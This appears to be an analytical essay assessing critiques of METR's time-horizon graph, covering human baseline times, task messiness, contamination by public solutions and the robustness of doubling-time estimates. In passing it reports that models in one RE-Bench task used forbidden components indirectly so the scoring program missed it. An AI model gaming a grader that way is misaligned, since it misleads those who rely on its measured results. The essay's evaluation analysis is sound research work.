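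METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve the issues. It also gave some of the issues to outside contractors (baseliners) and ran three AI models on all of them, usually five times each. The maintainers then scored the contractors' and models' solutions by hand, as they would when reviewing a colleague's code. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it into the project as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. METR also tried having contractors score solutions, but they agreed with each other much less than the maintainers did.

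The last three columns give each model's average score:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | none | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
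| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers is based on four issues, and two of those comparisons are flawed. The contractor on issue 8 hadn't produced something the maintainers could merge after 113 minutes, so that isn't a true completion time. The contractor on issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version of the task. Three of the four maintainer times are only five minutes, so a small error in them would change the ratios a lot. If issue 1 actually took the maintainer seven minutes, its ratio would drop from 16 to 12.

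Still, the gap is too big to be explained by rounding. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers added them in under five minutes, a contractor needed more than an hour and a half, and the three models made about 30 attempts between them and failed.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A rough check uses each model's horizon on the original task suite and METR's success curve to predict how well the model should do on the four issues that have both contractor and maintainer times. The predictions below assume a slope of 0.6 for every model.

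| Model | Horizon | Predicted success, using maintainers' times | Predicted success, using contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 min | 80% | 33% | 43% |

An average score gives partial credit, so it isn't quite a success rate, but all three models should still have done far better than they did if five minutes were the right length for issues 1, 9-2 and 11. The order of the contractors' times also fits the models' results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did well, or at least made progress, on the two issues that took contractors the least time, and scored nothing on the two that took the longest. With four issues, though, that would happen by chance one time in six.

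The contractors and the models seem to have struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and methods involved, and asked things like what bootstrapping was. The models had this background knowledge but had trouble navigating a real codebase. So the contractors' times may predict the models' results here without measuring what made the tasks hard for the models, and the match might not hold for other code or later models.

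### Whose time should count

Witkin concludes from this test that the human times, and therefore the time horizons, are almost certainly inflated. METR replies that its horizons describe low-context work. On that definition, the correct length for issue 1 is the 81 minutes a capable newcomer took, rather than the five minutes it took the maintainer, who had high context.

METR's definition is defensible as a measure of what AI can do. Like a new contractor, an AI agent usually starts a task without a maintainer's years of background, and the contractors' times better predicted which issues the models could solve than the maintainers' times did. But METR's web page also defines the time horizon by how long a "human expert" takes, and many readers will understand that as someone who does this work every day.

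Witkin has a stronger case about replacing workers. If a model fixes issue 1, it saves METR five minutes of a maintainer's time, not 81. The maintainers also needed an average of three and a half minutes to review each solution, so the saving could be less than two minutes even when the model gets it right. An employer who read "81-minute task" as 81 minutes of saved labor would be badly wrong, though about right if the alternative were to hire a freelancer who had never seen the code.

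HCAST times are not necessarily 5 to 18 times too long, because METR wrote the HCAST tasks for outsiders but did not prepare its internal issues that way. Kwa and colleagues expect lack of context to lengthen HCAST times too, but by less. They also note that their baseliners are probably more skilled than the average engineer, which would shorten the times. The net effect is unknown because METR has not published times for the same HCAST tasks from people who already knew them well.

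It also matters whether newcomers take several times as long on every task or just need a fixed amount of time to get oriented. On METR's four issues, the contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers. These differences vary much less than the ratios, so the extra time looks more like an hour or so spent learning the code.

A second small check by Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Other people had already estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, about as long as expected.

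Witkin's own example was a five-hour task that a more specialized engineer might do in one hour. If newcomers lose a fixed 80 minutes, the average gap on METR's four issues, a maintainer would need 3 hours 40 minutes for that task. If newcomers take 12 times as long on everything, the typical ratio on the same issues, a maintainer would need 25 minutes. The difference also matters for the growth rate, but four issues that took maintainers 20 minutes or less can't show which assumption is closer to the truth for tasks of several hours. Issue 9-1, which took a maintainer almost four hours, might have helped, but METR has no contractor's time for it.

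## What inspection of the tasks shows

Even if METR's human times were accurate, its tasks might be unlike real engineering work, and models might have seen the answers in training. Checking either point requires looking at the tasks themselves. METR's staff did this before publishing the graph, and Witkin later went through METR's public files to see how many tasks had public solutions.

### Five differences from real work

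Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores METR's tasks, they involve no other agents, they rarely limit resources, they rarely penalize a single mistake, and their surroundings stay the same unless the person or AI changes something. Witkin credits METR with being open about these differences.

A program scores the tasks, so answers have to come in a form it can check. This tends to exclude open-ended work and reduces the need for judgment about what would make a result good. Scoring programs also make mistakes. One RE-Bench task is to build a text-prediction model without certain standard components, and AI models sometimes used the forbidden components indirectly, in a way the program couldn't detect. Kwa and colleagues say this didn't meaningfully affect their results. For the next version of the suite, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks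 and changed the definitions of 40 more, almost a third in total. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors, or an easy way to get the points without doing the work.

The other four differences mostly make the tasks more forgiving. Nobody has to agree on a design with colleagues or outguess a competitor. No SWAA task and few HCAST tasks require rationing a limited resource. On HCAST, almost the only irreversible mistake is submitting an answer too early, whereas in chess one blunder can lose the game. METR avoided punishing tasks partly to save money on baselines, because more people would have failed them.

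Automatic scoring may matter most for the growth rate. AI developers train models by having them attempt problems that a program can score and reinforcing whatever works. Any task that METR can score automatically could also be used for this kind of training. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says that to avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would essentially have to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' own training problems, which is hard. If developers have come to rely more on such training, models may also have improved faster on METR's tasks than on work that no program can score. (In November 2026, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).)

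### The messiness score

To test whether such differences affect AI performance, Kwa and colleagues drew up a list of 16 features. They chose features that they expected to be more common in real tasks and to matter for AI performance. Two contractors and a researcher then marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task gets one point per feature, so its messiness score can be anything from 0 to 16. In this table the features are grouped by subject:

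| Subject | Features that add a point |
|---|---|
| Setting | Comes from real work and hasn't been simplified; has an unusual constraint that makes it harder; changes by itself; makes it hard to tell what caused an effect |
| Mistakes and resources | Uses up something limited; is hard to reset; allows early mistakes that permanently lower the score; has an opponent that exploits weaknesses |
| Scoring | Is not entirely automatic; leaves some criteria unclear; requires sensible judgment beyond the stated criteria; gives no way to check an answer along the way |
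| Extra demands | Coordinating things in real time; finding out new information; modifying oneself or one's tools; improving one's own general performance |

The tasks on the graph had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness went with an average success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. If this pattern continued in a straight line, a model that succeeded half the time on a task of average messiness would succeed about 3% of the time on an equally long task with a messiness score of 9. No task on the graph is that messy, so this is only a rough indication of how much messiness could matter for real work.

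Kwa and colleagues also found signs of the problem when they read records of the models' attempts. In one task, the instructions told the models they could read a manual stored on the same computer, but the models typically guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after getting an error. Models also had trouble judging whether their answers were right when they had no test to run. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length involved working out a hidden mathematical function when information about it was hard to get.

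But making a task messier doesn't always make it harder for an AI. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the folder names with random numbers, and gave the files meaningless names such as "final". It also stopped telling the person or AI which report to look in. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 went up from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the "AR report" named in the question, failed to find it because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but METR's method would have predicted a lower success rate on the messier version, because it took people more than twice as long.

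The researchers acknowledge a bias in the list of features. They picked features they thought would make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the score was likely to correlate with failure. They also warn that the score may work less well for much older or much newer models. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a later attempt to explain why models do well on some of METR's tasks and badly on others, concludes that several factors matter and that they are correlated in complicated ways.

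### Should the messier half have been the headline?

METR split the rated tasks into a messier half and a less messy half and plotted the models' success rates on each. No model then tested got above 30% on the messier half, which Witkin calls the most realistic, and he would have made this the headline result.

Kwa and colleagues emphasize that performance improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the less messy half. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was leveling off or much slower.

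These results are consistent because messier tasks also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores. If success on the short messy tasks rose by 40 points, it must have reached at least 40%. The models must have done much worse on the long messy tasks for the whole messier half to stay below 30%. So the figure Witkin cites reflects task length as well as messiness, and METR's main graph already takes length into account.

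It also isn't clear that messier tasks are more realistic. A task gets one of the 16 possible messiness points for coming from real work. A puzzle about a hidden function can score points for limiting guesses and requiring the solver to gather information, but few engineers do anything like it at work.

Using the messier half as the headline result would also have had practical problems. A graph of it would have covered only about two years, like METR's first attempt without SWAA. A success rate is also harder to interpret than a time horizon, because it depends on how many long tasks the benchmark includes. Still, anyone reading METR's prediction for the next decade should also have been told that models did noticeably worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

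METR's evidence on the growth rate is weaker than it appears. METR rated 104 tasks, split them into halves of about 52, and then divided each half again by length. The comparison includes at most 12 models, from the first GPT-4 to o3 and o4-mini. If the models always pass or always fail a given task, a success rate of 30% on 52 independent tasks has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because many of the tasks are similar to one another. With so little data, METR could have noticed if progress on messy tasks had stopped, but probably not if it had been, say, a quarter slower.

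The same gain in success rate can reflect different amounts of growth in time horizon. On METR's success curve with a slope of 0.6, going from 5% to 45% on tasks of a given length takes about 4.6 doublings of the horizon, while going from 45% to 85% takes about 3.2. If the messier tasks started from a lower success rate, the same 40-point gain could mean that horizons grew faster on them. METR plotted success rates for the messier and less messy halves of the tasks but didn't calculate a doubling time for either.

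A bigger limitation is that both halves consist of tasks that a program can score and that one worker can do alone. If developers' training has helped most with this kind of work, it could have raised the results on both halves, and METR's comparison would miss it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their checks on realism. They found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

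Megan Kinniment, who ran the messiness experiments, ranked METR's claims by confidence in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR was most confident that there was some kind of exponential trend on its own tasks, less confident in the exact doubling time, and less still in the individual horizons. It was least confident about how far these results apply to real software work. Witkin's criticism is strongest on that last point, which is the hardest to test with METR's own tasks. Maintainers' decisions to accept or reject AI-written code in real projects are more direct evidence.

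### How many tasks had public answers?

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the answers. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished for this reason, but it based some of them on problems that were already online. Witkin reports that about 34% of the full HCAST set has public solutions. METR used only part of that set for the graph, so he tried to work out how many tasks in that part have public solutions.

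Witkin used METR's public code repository to identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families on the graph, then looked up the contamination risk that the HCAST paper gives for each one. Eleven of the 35 families (31%) had public solutions, and another ten had public problems without public solutions, bringing the total to 21 (60%). He describes this as around one third with solutions in the training data and almost two thirds with some risk of contamination.

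Depending on what the eleven families he couldn't identify contain, the share of all 46 families with public solutions could be anywhere from 24% to 48%, and the share with anything public could be from 46% to 70%. Families also have no fixed number of tasks. The average is about two, but one family might have a single task and another ten, so a third of the families needn't contain a third of the tasks.

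Kwa had in fact already published a count by task, in another reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* in May 2025. It covers 91 of the 97 HCAST tasks:

| METR's label | Meaning | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Only METR has seen or used the task | 32 | 35% |
| Semi-private | Not explained | 2 | 2% |
| Public problem | The problem is online but the solution isn't | 22 | 24% |
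| Public solution | Both are online | 17 | 19% |
| Easy to memorize | The solution is online and looks especially easy to memorize | 18 | 20% |

Witkin's estimates for HCAST are fairly close to what the inspection found. Solutions were public for 38% of the tasks, compared with his estimate of 31%, and something was public for 63%, compared with his 60%.

Later in the essay, Witkin overstates the problem when he says contamination would have inflated results on as many as two thirds of "all tasks". HCAST supplies only 97 of the 170 tasks on the graph. METR wrote the 66 SWAA tasks for the graph and kept them unpublished, apart from an example or so. The seven RE-Bench problems are public, but METR stores their solutions in compressed files so that programs collecting training data won't pick them up. With these seven added to Kwa's count, something was public for about 38% of the whole suite,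 and solutions for about 21%.

The larger figure is more accurate for recent models, though. Since GPT-4, SWAA's tasks have been too easy to help distinguish one model from another, so the longer tasks determine almost all the differences between recent models. Some material was public for about 65% of those longer tasks, and solutions were public for about 36%.

None of these percentages measures how many solutions a model had memorized. Witkin writes that public solutions are "almost certainly" in the training data, but a model can be trained on a page without being able to reproduce it later. METR's labels could also understate how many tasks were publicly available. The HCAST contributor notes that METR has no sure way of knowing whether someone leaked a private task or an outsider wrote a very similar one.

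### What memorized solutions would do to the graph

A memorized solution raises a model's horizon by turning a failure into a success, especially on a long task that the model would otherwise have little chance of completing. The size of the effect can be estimated with a simple assumption. Suppose a model has memorized the same share of tasks at every length and always passes them, while its success on the rest follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. It then needs less than 50% on the tasks it hasn't memorized to get 50% overall, so its measured horizon is too long:

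| Share of tasks memorized | Success needed on the rest | Horizon too long by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 38% | 1.8 |
| 36% | 22% | about 4.3 |

The last row is the worst case for known public solutions, in which the model has memorized all of them. A factor of 4.3 is about 2.1 doublings.

Memorization makes the trend too steep only if newer models have memorized more than older ones. The HCAST contributor's reason to expect this is that later training data can only contain more of the tasks. The contributor wrote their own task in April 2024, so earlier models couldn't have seen it. But this doesn't apply to every public task, because a solution that was online long before GPT-4 could have helped the older models too.

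If GPT-2 had memorized nothing and o3 had memorized every public solution, about 2.1 of the eleven or twelve doublings between them would be spurious, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to a little over eight. The effect on the recent trend would be much larger, because only a little over four doublings separate the first GPT-4 from o3. If GPT-4 had also memorized nothing, about two of those would remain, so growth since 2023 would have been half as fast as it looked. In this extreme case, contamination would be a bigger problem than Witkin thinks, at least for anyone extrapolating from recent models.

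### Results on private tasks

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* drops the public tasks to see whether the trend changes. At first, the predicted date for month-long tasks was delayed to 2039. Kinniment suspected that this came from removing SWAA along with the public tasks, which left no tasks short enough for the early models to pass. Restoring SWAA reduced the delay to about half a year using all the models, and about two years using only those since GPT-4o.

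Kwa ran a similar check and got a doubling time of roughly eight months, compared with seven for the full suite. He stressed how uncertain this was. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide, and with only the private HCAST tasks, it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were more difficult at all among those under an hour. When he left out both SWAA and RE-Bench, the method barely worked, putting the date of month-long tasks somewhere between early 2026 and mid-2047 with 80% confidence.

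Eight months is also about what the worst case above would produce. The check therefore can't distinguish between models that memorized nothing and models that memorized every public solution. It does suggest that contamination didn't cause most of the growth since 2019, but that would be true even in the worst case.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on Time Horizon 1.1 as part of its analysis of modeling assumptions. It counted 34 of the 228 tasks as public: 28 from HCAST, all five remaining RE-Bench tasks and one from SWAA. For most models, leaving these out raised or lowered the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. The 80% horizons changed more, and for many recent models they fell.

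Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was the exception. Its 50% horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that involve improving a program's or model's performance. The drop is about three quarters of a doubling, so a few tasks can noticeably change a leading model's horizon even if the model hasn't memorized them.

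The results for Opus 4.5 are some evidence against widespread memorization. The model failed every attempt at three tasks on METR's public list, so making a task public doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed at it.

METR's comparison is reassuring about most models, but it may not cover all the tasks that worried Witkin. METR says its public listings ask people not to train on the tasks, which suggests that it counted as public only the tasks it had published itself. HCAST's labels also cover solutions posted by other people, so some of the tasks that METR treated as private in 2026 could have answers online.

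Removing public tasks also doesn't correct for a model's practice on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that the HCAST paper describes every task's subject. A developer could use those descriptions to produce or buy similar practice problems. According to the critique, only 14 tasks on the original graph took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell in 2025, so one or two extra successes there could noticeably lengthen a horizon. Most HCAST tasks of about that length are machine learning problems or cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

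Witkin doesn't accuse developers of targeting METR's graph. They have their own reasons to train models for programming and machine learning, and a model that improves through this training really is better at that work. But its time horizon would then rise faster than its ability in areas that developers have neglected, and it would rise on METR's private tasks just as on the public ones.

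## Whether the growth rate survives errors in the human times

If METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor, its trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope, because METR fits the line to the logarithms of the horizons. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving every horizon would delay the forecast arrival of a one-month horizon by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

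Witkin argues that the error grows with task length, because specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. The error could also differ between task sets, because METR paid contractors by the hour for HCAST, which may have slowed them, but timed its own staff on SWAA. If the HCAST times were all ten times too long and the SWAA times were right, the horizons of models from before 2023, which depend on SWAA, would stay about where they are, and o3's would fall from 110 minutes to 11. The doubling time from GPT-2 to o3 would then rise from 207 days to about 290. The recent growth rate would hardly change, because the horizons of models since GPT-4 would all fall by roughly the same factor.

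### When the error grows with task length

Witkin's objection can be expressed by assuming that a task with a recorded time of *t* really takes *c*·*t*^γ. The constant *c* is the error common to all tasks, and γ (gamma) sets how the error changes with task length. If γ is 1, every recorded time is off by the same factor. If γ is below 1, METR has exaggerated the times of long tasks more than those of short ones, as Witkin expects. If γ is above 1, it has exaggerated the times of short tasks more.

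Taking logarithms gives

log(true time) = log *c* + γ log *t*

A horizon is a task length, so the same conversion applies to it. On METR's trend line, the horizon doubles every *D* days. The true horizon grows by only γ doublings in that time, so it doubles every *D*/γ days. The constant *c* does not affect the doubling time.

The value of γ depends on how large the error is relative to the range of task lengths. Thomas Kwa's January 2026 note for METR puts that range at roughly a factor of 10,000. If METR's times for the longest tasks are ten times too long and its times for the shortest are right, the true range is only a factor of 1,000, which is 10,000 to the power of 0.75. γ is then 0.75, and the doubling time rises from 207 days to 276, or from about seven months to nine.

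Growth would be much slower only if the human times contained very large errors. γ would have to be 0.5 for the true doubling time to be twice METR's. If METR timed the two-second tasks correctly, an expert would then need only about two minutes for a task METR recorded at 110 minutes. The biggest gap METR found on its own code was a factor of about 18. Dividing o3's horizon by 18 and leaving GPT-2's unchanged gives a doubling time of 322 days.

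Kwa makes the same argument in the January note, without naming any critic. He says that with such a wide range of lengths, even an error correlated with length "wouldn't affect the doubling time much". This is a fair defence of the long-run growth rate if a doubling time a third longer counts as a small change. The error affects forecasts more, because it also shortens the horizon they start from. With a γ of 0.75 and correct times for two-second tasks, o3's horizon would be about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from there puts a 167-hour horizon just over seven years after o3's release, instead of three years and eight months.

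Kwa also says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope is "pretty similar" either way. Counting only from GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubles 13.7 times if it starts at half a second and 11.1 times if it starts at three, so growth would be nearly a quarter faster with the half-second figure. The fitted line would change less, since it also uses the models in between.

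### Recent growth is less secure

The wide range of lengths makes only the long trend robust to these errors. The horizons of the first GPT-4 and o3 differ by a factor of about 16, so a twofold error can shrink that range to about 8. This makes γ 0.75, the same value that a tenfold error gives over the whole graph.

In the revised paper, the doubling time is 207 days for all the models since 2019, and 172 days for models since 2023 on the longer tasks alone. This table applies the formula to both:

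| How many times more METR exaggerated the longest tasks than the shortest | Doubling time since 2019 (10,000-fold range) | Doubling time since 2023 (16-fold range) |
|---|---|---|
| Same error on both | 207 days | 172 days |
| 1.5 | 217 days | 201 days |
| 2 | 224 days | 229 days |
| 4 | 244 days | 344 days |
| 10 | 276 days | almost three years |

An error of about 1.6 would make the recent doubling time equal to the long-run one, and Kwa and colleagues already treat that difference as within the margin of error. They find that o3 lies above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but this kind of test can't detect a mistake in the human times that affects every model. The figures for the most recent models were also unstable, with the doubling time for models released in 2024 changing from 104 days in the March version of the paper to 143 in the revised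 version.

METR's own staff have raised this problem. In his January note for METR, Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks on the original graph that took people between one and four hours, so a few researchers' guesses could matter a good deal. But if METR guessed too low, growth sped up more than the graph shows.

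### Which way the errors run

For Witkin to be right about the slope, γ has to be below 1. The times from METR's internal code and from SWE-bench Verified, the two small sets that compare newcomers with people who know the code, allow a rough estimate. This table compares the shorter and longer issues in each set, using geometric means where there are several:

| Source | Shorter issues: expert | Shorter issues: newcomer | Longer issues: expert | Longer issues: newcomer | γ |
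|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's internal code | 5 min | 80 min | 20 min | 113 min | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.9 min | 33 min | 120 min | 132 min | 2.5 |

In both sets, the experts' speed advantage shrinks as the tasks get longer. It falls from a factor of 16 to a factor of 6 on METR's code, and from a factor of 8 to almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. This pattern would appear if people new to the code needed a fixed amount of time to learn it, however long the task. If METR had used the experts' times, its horizons would have been shorter but would have grown faster.

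Something like this happened when Kwa and colleagues used the expert estimates to calculate horizons on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect the trend was steeper because the estimates for the easiest issues were too low for people new to the code. With a γ of 2.5, the formula turns 143 days into 58, so an error of this size could account for the whole difference. Witkin is therefore right that errors that vary with task length can change the growth rate a lot, but in this case basing the times on people who know the code made growth look faster.

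The values of γ in the table are too uncertain to take literally. On METR's code, the longer end is a single issue, and the contractor's solution wasn't good enough to merge. If a mergeable solution would have taken that contractor more than about five hours and twenty minutes, γ would drop below 1. The expert times for SWE-bench Verified are guesses sorted into broad ranges, and 3.9 minutes is METR's midpoint for "under 15 minutes". With only four baselines in that range, a 95% confidence interval for the baseliners' average runs from about 6 minutes to three hours.

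The bigger gap in the evidence is that both sets mostly measure familiarity with a codebase, while Witkin's argument is about specialist skill, which may work differently. A cryptographer might be faster than a general programmer by a much larger factor on a week-long cryptography task than on a ten-minute one, because the programmer could spend days on an approach that can't work. METR has no times that would show whether this happens.

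Correcting most of the other known errors would count against Witkin's conclusion. Suppose baseliners spent five minutes of every HCAST task on instructions and submission. A task recorded as 10 minutes would really take 5, and one recorded as 160 minutes would take 155, so a 16-fold range would become a 31-fold one. γ would then be 1.24, and the doubling time since 2023 would fall from 172 days to 139. The long trend would barely change, because METR's timer for SWAA left out the instructions and subtracting five minutes makes little difference to o3's horizon.

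*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* both criticize averaging only the successful human times. This also understates the growth rate, because it shortens the estimated times for long tasks most.

If METR had exaggerated the HCAST times but not the SWAA times, models should succeed on the shortest HCAST tasks more often than the recorded times would predict. Kwa and colleagues instead found that success rates drop sharply from SWAA to HCAST, with models doing worse on HCAST than the fitted curve would suggest. GPT-3.5 scored 95% on SWAA and 1% on HCAST. This is weak evidence about the times, since HCAST tasks also require tool use and multiple steps.

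### What the shaded band leaves out

The band around METR's trend line comes from a three-level bootstrap. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original suite. It then draws tasks within each family, and the AI's attempts within each task, in the same way. From this sample it recalculates every model's horizon and fits a new trend line. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times runs from 166 to 240 days.

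An average round of resampling leaves out more than a third of the task families, a more drastic change than Witkin describes. He calls the changes minor, such as dropping or duplicating individual tasks. The slope stays fairly stable because the models' errors are correlated. When the program happens to draw hard tasks, every model's horizon falls, and the line moves down without tilting much.

The band still leaves out errors in the human times, as Witkin points out, but he doesn't mention that METR tested those separately in both the March and revised versions of the paper. Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much real baseline times varied, and calculated when the trend would reach a one-month horizon. They did this 10,000 times. Kwa wrote in a January note for METR that the noise had "minimal impact on the results". The researchers also combined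 this noise with the other sources of uncertainty they had tested, including the choice of models, and got an 80% interval for the date that was about two years wide.

A rough calculation suggests that the noise matters little because it is small compared with the range of task lengths. With three baselines per task, METR's recorded length for a task has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of its baseliners' long-run average. Task lengths span a factor of 10,000. If they are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, noise accounts for only about 3% of the variation in recorded lengths. This is equivalent to a γ of 0.97, which would lengthen the doubling time from 207 days to about 213.

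So Witkin's complaint that METR timed too few people per task does little to undermine the long-term trend. METR's test gave every task its own independent error, and across 170 tasks such errors largely cancel out. The test doesn't address his complaint about which people METR timed, because that choice could make long tasks in general look too long, and an error of that kind wouldn't cancel out.

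Some of METR's other checks address the problem more directly. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the baseliners whose ability they were most sure of. For tasks with at least two baselines, they also repeated it using only the fastest time for each task, then only the slowest. They ran these checks on a slightly different version of the data and describe the results as largely robust. This is some evidence that the slope doesn't depend on differences in speed among METR's recruits, but the fastest of two or three recruits could still be much slower than a specialist.

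### Could METR calculate a proper interval?

Witkin gives two reasons for calling proper intervals impossible. The easier one to deal with is that some people were timed more than once. A statistician could treat the logarithm of each time as the sum of the task's length, the person's usual speed and a random remainder, and estimate all three together. The effect would also be modest here, because METR's 286 successful baselines came from a pool of 140 people, or about two each. If each person had contributed exactly two and was just as fast or slow relative to others on every task, the second time would add nothing to what METR knew about baseliners' average speed. The interval for that average would then be about 41% wider than if 286 different people had taken part. In practice people's speed varies from task to task, so the increase would be smaller.

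The main obstacle is the bias in the sample, which more elaborate models of the existing data won't remove. In its March 2026 analysis, METR thought that Bayesian models, or models that let a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time, were relatively unlikely to give horizons outside its current intervals. But this is weak evidence about how long the tasks would take people METR never timed. To correct the bias, METR would need times from other engineers on the same tasks, especially the long ones.

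Until then, anyone can work out the effect of an error of plausible size. Suppose METR overstated the human times by a factor up to three times larger for the longest tasks than for the shortest, or the reverse. The doubling time since 2019 would then be between 185 and 235 days, a narrower range than METR's bootstrap interval. Over the 16-fold increase in time horizon since GPT-4, the same assumption gives a doubling time between 123 and 285 days, so recent growth could be much faster or much slower than the long-run trend.

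## What statistical reanalysis of METR's data shows

Several people have refitted METR's data with other statistical models. Most of these analyses take METR's tasks and human completion times as given, so their results mainly show how much the graph depends on METR's calculations.

### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* complains that people were drawing large conclusions about AI from the 14 tasks of one to four hours. The other tasks count for less because a model's results on very easy or very hard tasks are of little help in estimating where its success rate crosses 50%. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to just over an hour. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore adds almost no information.

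By a rough calculation, if a model passes half of 14 independent tasks, and would always pass or always fail any given task, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is 26 percentage points either way. On METR's success curve with a slope of 0.6, that makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of almost four in each direction. METR would need about four times as many tasks to reduce that to a factor of two.

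A few unusual tasks can also change a model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. According to the December critique, this is because the model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. That range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The critic suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model for such contests because the skill is dangerous, in which case the 59-minute horizon partly reflects Anthropic's safety policy.

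METR's staff accept that there are too few long tasks. On the first suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under two hours to over 20, a factor of eleven. In the January note for METR, Thomas Kwa admitted having no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa thought the first suite had been large enough at the start, but that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem.

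Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. On this suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. This interval is much narrower than the earlier one, but METR had human baselines for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14. It estimated the lengths of the rest and calculated the interval as if those estimates were exact.

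The April critique proposes adding more long tasks. A METR researcher replied that money isn't the only obstacle. METR had built a set of longer tasks with another research group, but they were less like the existing tasks than METR had hoped, and models seem to have solved part of the set while it was still in development. According to another reply, even the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and few jobs of more than 16 hours are fully self-contained. The first researcher said the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was beyond what METR could measure accurately with Time Horizon 1.1. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

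METR can be fairly sure that one model beats another even when the intervals for both horizons are wide. The April critique points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly better. But most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and a harder set would lower both horizons together. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

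### Does the fitted curve create the trend?

In the December critique, the author also suspects that METR's use of a logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. The author took only each model's overall success rate on HCAST, assumed the same slope for every model, and got much the same straight line. So METR's method would have given a similar trend without any information about which tasks a model had passed.

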